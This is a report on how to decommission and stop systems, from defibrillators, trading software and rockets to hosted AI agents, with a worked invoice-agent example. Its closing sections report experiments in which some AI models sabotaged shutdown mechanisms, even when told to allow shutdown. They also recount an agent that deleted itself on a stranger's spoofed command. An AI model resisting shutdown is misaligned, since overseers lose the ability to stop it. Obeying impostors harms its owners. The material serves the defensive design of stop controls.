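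Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, tested how 15 defibrillators on a heart simulator responded to a magnet. Eight, from four manufacturers, responded at once and stayed inhibited for the full eight hours of the test. The other seven, all made by Biotronik, did not respond to the magnet for five to seven minutes after a clinician had finished reading the device's settings, and continued to deliver shocks during that time. They also turned their treatment back on after eight hours under the magnet.

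If a nurse tapes a magnet over one of these devices at 10 p.m., the patient can receive shocks again from 6 a.m. with the magnet still in place. Özkartal and colleagues advise lifting the magnet for a couple of seconds and replacing it before the eight hours are up. Kreimer and colleagues consider this impractical in palliative care and recommend reprogramming the device within that time. Reprogramming is safer because it does not depend on somebody remembering when to lift the magnet. The bench tests covered only a few models, so others may respond differently.

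Some Boston Scientific defibrillators have a setting that keeps shocks off after a magnet is removed, according to *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*. With that setting on, a stray magnet could leave a patient without protection they still want. A clinician who needs to know whether shocks are on should therefore read the device's settings rather than infer it from whether a magnet is present.

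### Shocks still active near death

Although reprogramming an implanted defibrillator is simple, many patients die with its shocks still turned on. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 1,606 patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. The treatment for fast heart rhythms was still active in 58% of them when they died.

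Some of those deaths were sudden, so nobody could have acted in advance. The share with active treatment falls to 55% if the 162 sudden deaths are left out, and to 50% if the 157 deaths of unknown cause are left out as well. Some patients may also have had their devices reprogrammed elsewhere, which would make the true share even lower.

The share of patients whose treatment was off at death rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. Clinicians had turned off the treatment in 59% of patients who died of cancer and 45% of those who died of heart failure, whose course is harder to predict. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* (Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study at a Tokyo hospital, found that 12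 of 51 patients who died of worsening heart failure (24%) had had their defibrillators turned off.

Hospital records seldom show whether the active devices delivered shocks. Sweden requires doctors to remove defibrillators after death, so researchers there could check the devices themselves. Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* describes a study in which they read the memories of 125 working devices from 26 pathology departments. About half of the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, and in half of those patients the shocks were still active an hour before death. Six patients with such an order received an average of 5.6 shocks during a run of dangerous rhythms. Most of the Swedish patients (82%) had received their device after an earlier dangerous rhythm, compared with about a third of the Dutch patients, so shocks may be rarer in the Dutch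 group.

Gerstenfeld, a cardiologist, suggests why the shock function of implanted defibrillators is left on at the end of life. The specialists who implant the devices are often absent from end-of-life care, and the doctors who provide that care may not know that the patient has one. Patients may not know that it can be turned off. Deactivation works, but often nobody is responsible for raising it. An organisation can have the same problem with any system that outlasts the team that installed it. To avoid this, the organisation can name, at installation, the person who will decide when to retire the system and the events that should prompt the decision.

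### Retired code that ran again

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The software concerned, a router, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones that it sent to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's. The trouble built up in stages:

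- In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The retired function had now lost the part that told it when to stop.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated the old function.
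- A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

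Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which returned them to an earlier version that still contained the retired Power Peg function. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Going back to an earlier version is often a sensible response to a bad update, so an organisation that removes a dangerous function should also remove it from the versions its staff would restore in an emergency.

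Knight had also missed a warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who did might have taken the wording to mean that Power Peg was safely off.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight probably could also have prevented it by deleting Power Peg in 2003, because the eighth server would then have had no such function to run. Using a new flag for the new code would probably have worked too, because the old function would have stayed dormant even on the missed server. When a function is retired, its trigger needs to be retired with it.

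Deleting the code is not always practical. Aircraft makers, for example, may use one program in several models and leave some functions switched off in each. Engineers call this *deactivated code*, as distinct from *dead code*, which remains in a program by mistake. Power Peg began as deactivated code, since Knight knew about it in 2003, but became something close to dead code because Knight no longer checked what could start it.

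Anyone who keeps deactivated code needs evidence that it cannot run by accident. They need to identify every setting, message or call that could start it, and work out whether a single fault or mistaken entry would be enough. Testers should try to start the code in the finished system under each of these conditions. They need to repeat these tests after any change to the surrounding software, since Knight's change in 2005 altered what Power Peg would do if it ran, even though Power Peg was still retired. Testing only that the rest of the program works provides little evidence about the dormant part.

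### A function that outlived its purpose

Power Peg ran after Knight had retired it. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because nobody had retired one of its functions. It veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The function was part of the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, it aligned the unit by working out which way was down and which way was north. Its results were meaningless after liftoff, but it was set to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight.

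The setting, which kept alignment running, came from Ariane 4. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could resume without realigning the unit, which would have taken 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the setting, but the engineers kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. One number in the alignment calculation depended on that speed, and it exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit signed integer the software used for it. The error shut down the backup unit and, within a tenth of a second, the active one, which ran the same software. The main computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The alignment function would have stopped by itself about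 ten seconds later.

The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. According to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it added that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". A function with a limited purpose should stop once that purpose ends, and in this case lift-off was a better signal to stop than a timer.

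The engineers' caution was reasonable, since changing working software can introduce new faults. But keeping the function also required testing, because the rocket had changed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path, and that such a test would have exposed the failure. Anyone reusing a system can check whether the new system needs each function. If it doesn't need one, they still need to test either the system without that function or the function in its new conditions.

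The unit's specification also required its processor to shut down after any error. This works for a random hardware fault, because a backup can take over, but the rule shut down two units whose hardware was healthy. The board recommended that sensors instead keep sending their best estimates.

### Disabling a machine that nobody can reach

Satellite operators have to permanently disable a machine they cannot touch. At the end of a mission, they *passivate* the satellite by removing its stored energy, typically by venting leftover propellant and discharging the batteries. A tank or battery that bursts years later could scatter debris across other satellites' orbits. They also need a sure way to end the satellite's transmissions, because a stray signal can interfere with other users of the same frequency.

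The order of steps matters as much in deactivating a satellite as it does in shutting down a chemical plant. The satellite needs power to receive commands, so its operators have to vent the propellant and silence the transmitter before they cut off the power. Once the power is off, they can't correct a mistake. If they drain the batteries but leave the solar panels connected, sunlight could switch the electronics on again.

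Proof that a satellite has been properly passivated has to come from before the last step of deactivation, because a silent satellite may instead have lost its radio while its tanks were full. Operators should therefore confirm the tank pressure and battery state while the satellite can still report them, and afterwards listen for signals when its panels are in sunlight.

### Taking a system out of service

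Two US government guides describe how to retire ordinary computer systems: the Bureau of Land Management's *Information System Decommissioning Guide* (2011) and one from the General Services Administration (GSA), which supports other federal agencies. Neither was written for autonomous systems, but together with the failures above they suggest a procedure. The example here is an insurer retiring a model that flags claims for fraud investigation.

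1. **Find the dependants.** The Bureau of Land Management requires a list of every connection to another system and the change that each will need. The insurer should also check its access logs, over a long enough period. A report that runs once a year will not appear in a month of logs.
2. **Provide the replacement.** The bureau moves data and functions to the new system first, and named officials sign a certificate that this has succeeded before decommissioning begins. The insurer's investigators need another way to choose claims. If nothing has to replace the system, the bureau allows this step to be skipped.
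3. **Revoke access in both directions.** Staff and other programs lose the ability to call the model. The model loses its own accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, and the insurer cancels any pending actions, such as letters already queued for customers. GSA includes test environments and user accounts among the components to look for.
4. **Preserve the records.** A customer may dispute a refused claim long after the model has gone, so the insurer keeps the model's decisions, the version that made them and a record of the decommissioning itself.
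5. **Remove or disable the system.** This covers every server, along with the backups and installation scripts that could put the model back. If some part has to stay, the insurer should treat it as deactivated code.
6. **Verify the result.** Someone who did not do the removal compares each server with the list and tries to call the model from every system that used it. They should also set up a new server in the standard way and check that the model does not reappear. The bureau ends with a review and a second signed certificate.

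It helps to leave the system blocked but installed for a while between the third and fifth steps. If the insurer has overlooked a program that depends on the model, that program will fail while the model is still easy to restore. The waiting period should include any rare but regular event, such as the end of the financial year. It also needs a fixed end date and a person responsible for the removal. Otherwise the blocked model may stay installed for years, as Power Peg did for nine.

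The guides allow for the possibility that someone may want the old system back. GSA tells agencies to archive the software, data and documentation "necessary to bring back the system if required". This is prudent for an obsolete payroll program but a poor default for a system withdrawn because it was dangerous or unlawful, since anyone with access to the archive could restore it. The organisation should decide at the start how permanent it wants the deactivation to be. If investigators need a copy of a dangerous system, the organisation can store it apart from the working servers and require new approval to open it.

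### Proving that an AI model is gone

Destruction is the hardest degree of deactivation to prove for an AI model. A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set during training, which are stored in ordinary files. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the files leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original cannot show how many copies exist.

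Suppose a court orders a company to delete a face-recognition model. The company can offer several kinds of evidence, each with a gap:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion log | The company removed certain files from certain places | Copies elsewhere |
| An inventory of copies, with access records | The company traced the copies it knew about | Copies that nobody recorded |
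| Destruction of the encryption key | Nobody can read the copies locked with that key | Unencrypted copies, or a copy of the key |
| A search by an outside inspector | The searched systems hold no copy | Systems outside the search |
| A signed statement by a senior manager | Someone is accountable if a copy turns up | Whether the statement is true |

The evidence of deletion is strongest if the company prepared for it before anyone asked. A company that has always kept the weights encrypted, in a few known places, with a record of each access, can account for them fairly well. If engineers copied the model to their own machines, the company cannot reconstruct that record afterwards. If the company published the weights for download, it cannot delete them from other people's computers.

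Withdrawing a model from users is a much weaker step than deactivating it for good. After the June 2026 withdrawal that Perez recounts, Anthropic could restore access because the models still existed.

An order also has to define what counts as the model. Developers save intermediate versions during training, adapt a finished model for other purposes, and sometimes train a new model on an old one's outputs. Deleting the named file leaves all of these in place. Deleting the training photographs doesn't remove the model, and a company that keeps the photographs could use them to train a similar one. The order should therefore cover the data, the weights, the saved versions and the models derived from them, including any that suppliers or customers hold.

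Even after deleting a model completely, a company can build an equivalent one with new data. If the concern is what the company does with face recognition, a ban on using it is easier to check than deletion. An inspector can look for working cameras, matching software and staff who respond to its alerts, whereas a hidden copy of the weights may leave no visible sign until someone runs it.

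## Making the control work when the system fails

The equipment used to take over from a system or stop it can itself break. The worst time for this to happen is when the system has also failed, and the two are likely to fail together if they share a part. Suppose a warehouse cart's stop routine is part of the program that drives the cart. If the program freezes with the motor running, the stop routine freezes too.

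### Keeping the control separate

Engineers look for shared parts in four places. The table shows how each could defeat the cart's stop, and a remedy.

| Shared part | How the stop fails with the cart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The battery fails, and so does a brake that needs electricity | A spring-loaded brake |
| Sensing | The navigation scanner misses a person, so the stop has no reason to act | A second scanner of another type, or a contact bumper |
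| Logic | The driving program freezes with the stop routine inside it | A separate safety controller |
| Actuation | The motor controller ignores the order to brake | A switch that cuts the motor's supply directly |

A second copy of the same part gives little protection against a design mistake, as Ariane 5's two identical measuring units showed. A separate controller also gives little protection if the driving program can change its settings.

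In tests, some AI models have interfered with shutdown, so stopping a system should be possible without the model's cooperation. Perez concludes that it should depend on controls that the system cannot alter, disable or bypass. For a software agent, these controls lie outside the model.

Perez notes that process plants commonly shut down if their valves lose electricity or air supply, although the standard for such plants does not require this. This design also reveals a broken wire at once, because the plant stops.

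A stop that triggers when power is lost is the wrong choice where the stop itself is dangerous. For example, a dead battery on the launch pad must not set off the explosive charges that destroy a stray rocket. These charges need power to fire, so a broken wire could disable them without any sign. This kind of stop therefore needs its own backup power supply and a circuit that continually checks the wiring.

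### Watchdogs

A *watchdog* is a timer that acts when a regular signal stops. The cart's driving program might send a pulse every 50 milliseconds, and each pulse restarts the timer. If 150 milliseconds pass without a pulse, the watchdog cuts the motor's power, and the brake closes.

If the stop relies on the watchdog, its 150-millisecond delay counts towards the stopping time and adds 240 mm to the distance at which the cart must detect a walking person.

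The program should send its pulse to the watchdog timer only after it has read the sensors, calculated a command and checked the result. If a separate routine sends the pulses, they may continue after the rest of the program has frozen. Some watchdogs also treat a pulse that comes too early as a fault, since a program stuck in a short loop may send pulses too fast. The watchdog needs its own clock, because if it shares the program's clock and that clock stops, the watchdog will stop too.

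A watchdog checks only that a program sends its pulses on time, so it will not detect a program that steers the cart towards a wall while still sending them. The cart also needs a monitor that checks its speed and position, like the one in the Simplex architecture.

### When the link is lost

A remotely supervised machine can use the signal from its supervisor in the same way. When the signal stops, the machine can't determine whether its own radio, the network or the control room has failed. It needs a plan it can carry out alone, and the supervisor needs to know that plan in advance.

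How long the machine can wait depends on what the supervisor does. If a remote driver is steering at 30 km/h, a half-second gap leaves the vehicle unsteered for about 4 m. If the supervisor only approves a new route occasionally, the machine can safely carry on for longer. The right plan also depends on where the machine is.

| Machine | At first | If the link stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart among people | Stop | Stay stopped |
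| Delivery robot halfway across a road | Finish crossing | Wait on the pavement |
| Survey drone | Hold its position | Land at a chosen site while it has enough charge |
| Cargo ship | Slow down and keep avoiding other ships | Go to an agreed waiting area |

Commands sent before the link breaks may arrive late, when they no longer fit the situation. The machine should discard any that are older than a set limit. Once the link returns, the machine should report what it has done and wait for a person to approve any new movement.

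NASA's requirement *HR-39* applies the same principle to crewed spacecraft. If communication fails or the crew is incapacitated, the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe without help from the crew or the ground. Fail-operational functions such as life support must keep running.

People at the other end of the link face the same uncertainty. In May 2017, about four minutes into the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, ground controllers lost contact and a safety officer terminated the flight. The company later found a programming error in the ground equipment, as O'Callaghan recounts in Aerospace America. The officer could not have known this, and letting a possibly stray rocket keep flying would have been risky. A second receiver with different software might have shown that the data were still arriving.

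One remedy is to put an autonomous termination system on board the rocket, where it can keep monitoring the flight when the rocket is over the horizon. The system decides within milliseconds. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person might take three to five seconds.

### How likely a stop is to fail

Engineers can estimate how often a stop will fail when someone needs it. Suppose one *channel*, a complete path from sensor to brake, develops a dangerous undetected failure once per million hours on average, and a technician tests the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Such a failure would prevent the stop and stay hidden until someone tests the channel or needs it.

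A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average. With a failure rate λ and a test interval T, the *average probability of failure on demand* is therefore

PFD = λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this is also the average share of time the channel is out of action, here about 38 hours a year. The number does not depend on how often someone needs the stop.

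If a second channel can also stop the cart by itself, and the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, this chance is (λT)²/3, or 0.000026, which is about 170 times lower than with one channel.

In practice, some faults disable both channels at once. Water may get into a shared cabinet, or a technician may set both sensors wrongly. If a fraction β of failures has such a common cause, the formula becomes

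PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2.

With β at 5%, this is 0.000023 + 0.000219, or about 0.00024. Common causes account for about 90% of the total, and the second channel makes the total only 18 times lower than with a single channel. Cutting β to 2% would help about as much as halving the failure rate of both channels.

These formulas are simplified versions of those in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They leave out repair time and faults that the equipment detects itself. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the full formulas.

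The standard sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a rarely needed function, SIL 1 requires an average probability of failure below 0.1, SIL 2 below 0.01, SIL 3 below 0.001 and SIL 4 below 0.0001. The table applies these bands to several versions of the cart's stop.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure | About one failure in | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.0044 | 230 demands | SIL 2 |
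| One channel, tested monthly | 0.00037 | 2,700 demands | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 0.00024 | 4,100 demands | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, no common cause | 0.000026 | 39,000 demands | SIL 4 |
| Three channels, any two of which must agree | 0.00039 | 2,500 demands | SIL 3 |

The last arrangement is slightly worse than two channels at stopping the cart, but better at avoiding false stops. When either of two channels can stop the cart alone, a false alarm in either one stops it, whereas a single false alarm among three channels has no effect. The calculation follows the 61508 Association in multiplying the common-cause share by 1.5 for this arrangement, which raises it to 7.5%.

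A small probability of failure can still matter in a large fleet. If 1,000 carts each need to be stopped once in ten years, the fleet needs 100 stops a year. A stop would fail about every two years if each cart had one channel, and about every 41 years if each had two.

### What the formulas leave out

In the formulas, the yearly test finds every fault. The 61508 Association works through a more realistic case, a system that protects a plant against high pressure using three pressure sensors, a controller and two shut-off valves. With perfect tests, the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777. A higher share of common-cause failures in the parts with three channels lowers this factor to 717.

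The figure falls to 295 when the calculation allows for imperfect tests. For example, the valve test finds only 85% of dangerous faults because it does not check whether a closed valve leaks internally. Such a fault remains until someone restores the valve to as-new condition. If the yearly test of the single-channel cart found 90% of faults and the owner replaced the equipment every ten years, the cart's probability of failure would nearly double, to 0.0083.

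In the first version of the plant calculation, the valves account for about 80% of the probability of failure and the controller for less than 0.2%, so a better controller would barely improve this stop. A designer should work out each part's share before spending money on improving any part.

The formulas also hold only if parts fail at random and at a constant rate. They leave out wear, software mistakes, wrong wiring, attackers, and technicians who bypass a sensor and forget to restore it. IEC 61508 therefore has separate requirements for how engineers design the equipment and write its software. A stop with a 0.00024 probability of failing on demand meets the numerical part of SIL 3, but it must also meet these requirements to qualify.

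They also can't show whether the stop will be strong enough or what people will still have to do. Both need to be tested on the real machine.

### Starship's delayed break-up

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster for the first time. Fires in the booster cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of the rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* (2023). The failure did not disable the autonomous safety system, which still issued a command to destroy the rocket.

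The rocket then broke up only "after an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA (2023) to SpaceX. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds (Foust, 2023, *Starship after the dust settles*). SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, but the charges should have torn the tanks open and ignited the propellant almost at once. Musk thought that thicker air lower down had probably helped to break up the rocket, and that it needed more detonation cord.

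The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, and the pieces fell into the water. A vehicle travelling at 500 m/s would cover 20 km in 40 seconds, which could take it from a safe area to a town.

This system would have passed a check that ended with "command sent" or "detonators fired". The test has to cover the last physical step at full size, and the control should measure its own effect. On a rocket, it could check that tank pressure is falling. On the cart, a wheel sensor checks that the wheels have stopped, and a second power cutoff acts if they are still turning after half a second.

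The FAA's letter lists 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX later said it had enhanced and requalified the system. The FAA did not release the investigation report, so outsiders cannot check which part of the design was too weak.

### The 737 MAX cutout switches

The stop control on the Boeing 737 MAX worked, but using it left the pilots with a task that could be too heavy for them. The aircraft's *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail, moves to trim the nose up or down. A function called MCAS moved it automatically to push the nose down when the main wing met the air at too steep an angle.

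According to the FAA's (2020) review of the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so one false reading could activate it. Pilots could trim the nose back up with electric switches, but MCAS reset when they released the switches and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount. Eventually the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

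After the first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots were to use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. This stopped MCAS, which could move the stabiliser only through the electric trim, but it also meant that the pilots had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit.

The wheel is hard to turn when the aircraft is badly out of trim. Satcom Guru (2019) explains that when the pilots pull back on the column to keep the nose up, they add to the load on the screw that moves the stabiliser. Letting go would ease the load, but the nose would drop. Higher speed makes the wheel even harder to turn because the air pushes harder on the tail.

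Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crew called for the cutout about 35 seconds after MCAS took over, according to The Seattle Times. Turning the wheel by hand did not bring the nose up. The Air Current, citing the preliminary findings, reported that the crew then restored the electric trim and MCAS pushed the nose down a last time.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) for not evaluating why the crew had not trimmed the nose up electrically. According to AINonline (2022), the board argued that doing so before using the cutout switches, as expected under Boeing's procedure, would have kept the control forces manageable.

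That may be right, but then the switches were an adequate stop only if the crew first did something else correctly, under pressure and within seconds. The board also criticized the report for not examining whether the pilots understood how speed affects the forces. A separate switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have let the pilots keep using electric trim. They would still have needed the full cutout for a fault in the electric trim itself.

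The changes that the FAA required before the aircraft returned to service reduce the reliance on the switches:

- MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts once per event, and stops while the pilots still have enough control through the column.
- The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and shut down wrong ones, so that safety does not depend on how fast a pilot reacts.
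- Boeing separated wires in the trim system that had been too close together.

The FAA also required an analysis and tests of the forces on the wheel. Boeing used flight tests and simulation to calculate the forces, and a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could turn the wheel. The FAA accepted the results up to the maximum operating speed. Any manual substitute should be tested this way, in the worst condition in which it may be needed and with the weakest person who may have to use it.

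### Malware in the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they reached the controllers through the company's office and plant networks and installed malware known as Triton, which could have kept the controllers from starting a shutdown. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

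American prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the safety system to appear normal while it was unsafe. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down twice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The intruders were discovered during an investigation of a shutdown.

The controllers therefore helped by stopping the plant when they detected a fault in themselves, but the attackers' mistakes also helped. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), by the US government's team for industrial computer security, warned that the attackers had probably fixed the bugs. It added that disabling a safety controller does not by itself cause an accident, because a separate system runs the process, though an attack on both would be the worst case.

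Redundancy offers little protection against an attack. A controller with several processors can survive the random failure of one, but if an attacker changes the program they all run, they will all make the same mistake. Because this shared failure is deliberate, it can't be predicted by a value of β (the fraction of failures that have a common cause) estimated from past equipment failures.

Operators can defend against this by limiting who and what can reach the controllers. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on a separate network, keeping the controllers in locked cabinets, and connecting the computers used to program them to nothing else. If other programs need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send the data out without letting anything in.

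The controllers in the Saudi plant also had a physical key switch that had to be set to "program" before anyone could load new software. ICS-CERT advises using that setting only when necessary, and the FBI adds that an alarm should show whenever the switch is set to it. This protection costs almost nothing, but it works only if staff turn the key back afterwards.

### Stop commands from strangers

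An intruder can also do harm by ordering a system to stop. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent should have checked who was giving the order, and permission to stop it should not have allowed anyone to take it over.

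Before it obeys a remote stop command, a machine should check four things:

1. **The sender.** The command carries a digital signature that only an authorised person's key can produce. A name or a telephone number proves little.
2. **The time.** A counter or time stamp shows that the command is new. Otherwise someone could record a genuine command and send it again the next day.
3. **The target.** The command names the machine and the kind of stop, so that nobody can redirect an order for one cart to another.
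4. **The permission.** A shift supervisor may be allowed to stop one cart but not the whole fleet.

These checks must not become another way for the stop to fail. If the machine has to check signatures with a central server, a network fault will block the command. The machine can instead store what it needs to verify them itself. The operator should also keep a spare key somewhere safe, in case the usual holder is unreachable.

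A physical button on the machine usually needs no such checks, because a stranger has to be present to press it and can stop only that machine. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranksters. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. In London, anyone can press the buttons, and the law deters misuse with a fine.

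More people should be able to stop the cart than to start it, because a false stop only delays it by a few minutes, while a false restart could injure someone. Where an abrupt stop is dangerous, even a genuine stop command should trigger a controlled stop. An impostor who gets past the checks can then make a car pull over but cannot halt it in a fast lane.

If a machine stops whenever it loses its link, signatures can't prevent someone from stopping it by jamming the radio. The designer can't remove that possibility without giving up the protection against a lost link. The machine therefore needs a response to losing the signal that is safe wherever someone might jam it, and a way to report to its operator afterwards where the signal was lost.

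## Stopping AI agents and hosted models

In an *AI agent*, an AI model decides what to do and ordinary software does it. These parts often run on several computers that belong to different companies, so a command that halts one part can leave the others working.

### The parts of a running agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent has five kinds of parts:

- The *model* reads an invoice and produces text, such as a request to pay 4,000 into a certain bank account. It cannot pay anything by itself.
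- The *program* sends the invoice to the model, reads the reply and carries out the request.
- The *tools* are the services the program can use, here a mailbox, an accounting system and the bank's payment service.
- The *credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use those tools.
- The *servers* run the model and the program. The model is usually *hosted*, meaning that it runs on its provider's servers and customers reach it over the internet. The program runs on servers that the company owns or rents.

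If the model stops answering, the program can still carry out the requests it has already received. If the program stops, the bank still has the payments the program sent and will accept the same credentials from another copy of it.

Telling an agent to stop works only if the model complies. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most of them resist more often. The tasks were artificial. In a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%, which is still far too high for a stop control.

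It is better to stop an AI agent through the program that carries out the model's instructions than through the model itself. The program is conventional software, and output that objects to a shutdown has no effect until the program acts on it. Revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connection works regardless of what the model outputs.

### Six points of interruption

Perez identifies six points at which someone can halt an agent. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

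| Point | Who usually controls it | What survives the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's output | The model provider | Requests the model has already made, which the program may still carry out |
| 2. The program's access to tools | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route to the same result |
| 3. The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The model, payments already sent, and the ability to start the program elsewhere |
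| 4. The model's servers | The model provider | The program, with its earlier instructions to the bank still in progress |
| 5. The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Agents on processors that someone already owns, since export controls govern buying chips, not running them |
| 6. The electricity supply | The utility or data centre | Everything the agent has done elsewhere, though the logs may be damaged |

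The fifth point is mostly hypothetical. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their licence key, but Perez found no law or standard in force that covers stopping an agent at the processors. Perez also notes that groups of agents have another weak point, the channel they use to communicate.

The company that uses the invoice agent has direct control over only the second point and perhaps the third. It should start with the second, because blocking access to the bank stops new payments from every copy of the program, while shutting down one server stops only the copy on that server.

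None of the six stops cancels a pending action or reverses a completed one. Someone can still cancel a payment that is waiting at the bank, but once the money has reached another account, they have to get it back. Stopping the agent therefore has to include searching for actions it has already started or completed.

### An agent that pays the wrong supplier

At 10:40 one morning, a supplier, Northgate Tools, phones to ask why it has not been paid. A clerk finds that the agent has confused it with another supplier, Northgate Tiling, and sent that firm ten payments of 4,000 each. The names and figures are invented.

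A few hours without payments would do little harm, and the clerk is free to take over. The clerk changes a setting at the bank so that every payment needs a person's approval. The agent can still prepare payments but can no longer send them without that approval. This is supersession, because payments continue under the clerk's command.

The company handles 60 invoices a day. If each check takes ten minutes, the clerk needs ten hours. A simple rule-based program can handle the routine invoices. It pays an invoice only if it matches an order and the bank account is one the company used for that supplier before installing the agent. If 45 invoices pass, the clerk has 15 left to check, which takes two and a half hours.

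The condition about the bank account is needed because the agent may have written the wrong details into the supplier records, and a clerk or program that relies on those records would repeat the mistake. For the same reason, the clerk should verify payees by checking contracts or phoning a known number, not by relying on the agent's explanation.

There is also a risk of paying twice. If the clerk pays Northgate Tools by hand while the agent's payment for another of its invoices is still queued, nobody may notice that both cover the same bill. The clerk should hold the agent's queue before paying anything by hand, then disengage the agent in this order:

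1. **Revoke the payment credentials at the bank.** Deleting them from the program is not enough, because another copy may hold them. The company also has to close indirect routes. The agent might be able to mark an invoice as approved in the accounting system, which sends its own batch of payments to the bank overnight.
2. **Cancel the queued jobs.** These may be in the program, in the overnight batch or at the bank with a later payment date. The clerk should compare all three lists, since the agent's own list may be incomplete.
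3. **Copy the logs.** The company needs the invoices, the model's replies, every instruction to a tool and the queue as it stood. Some of this may exist only in the running program's memory, so it is worth saving before the program stops. With payments already blocked, there is time to do so.
4. **Halt the program and anything that restarts it.** Cloud services often restart a program that has stopped, and a scheduled task may launch a new copy at midnight.
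5. **Check the result.** Someone tries the old credentials, confirms that the bank refuses them, and watches the account for the next day.

Halting the program first would have left behind working credentials and several unsent payments. With the order given here, the company can repair the agent, perhaps by making it match suppliers by number instead of name, and restart it under the existing approval.

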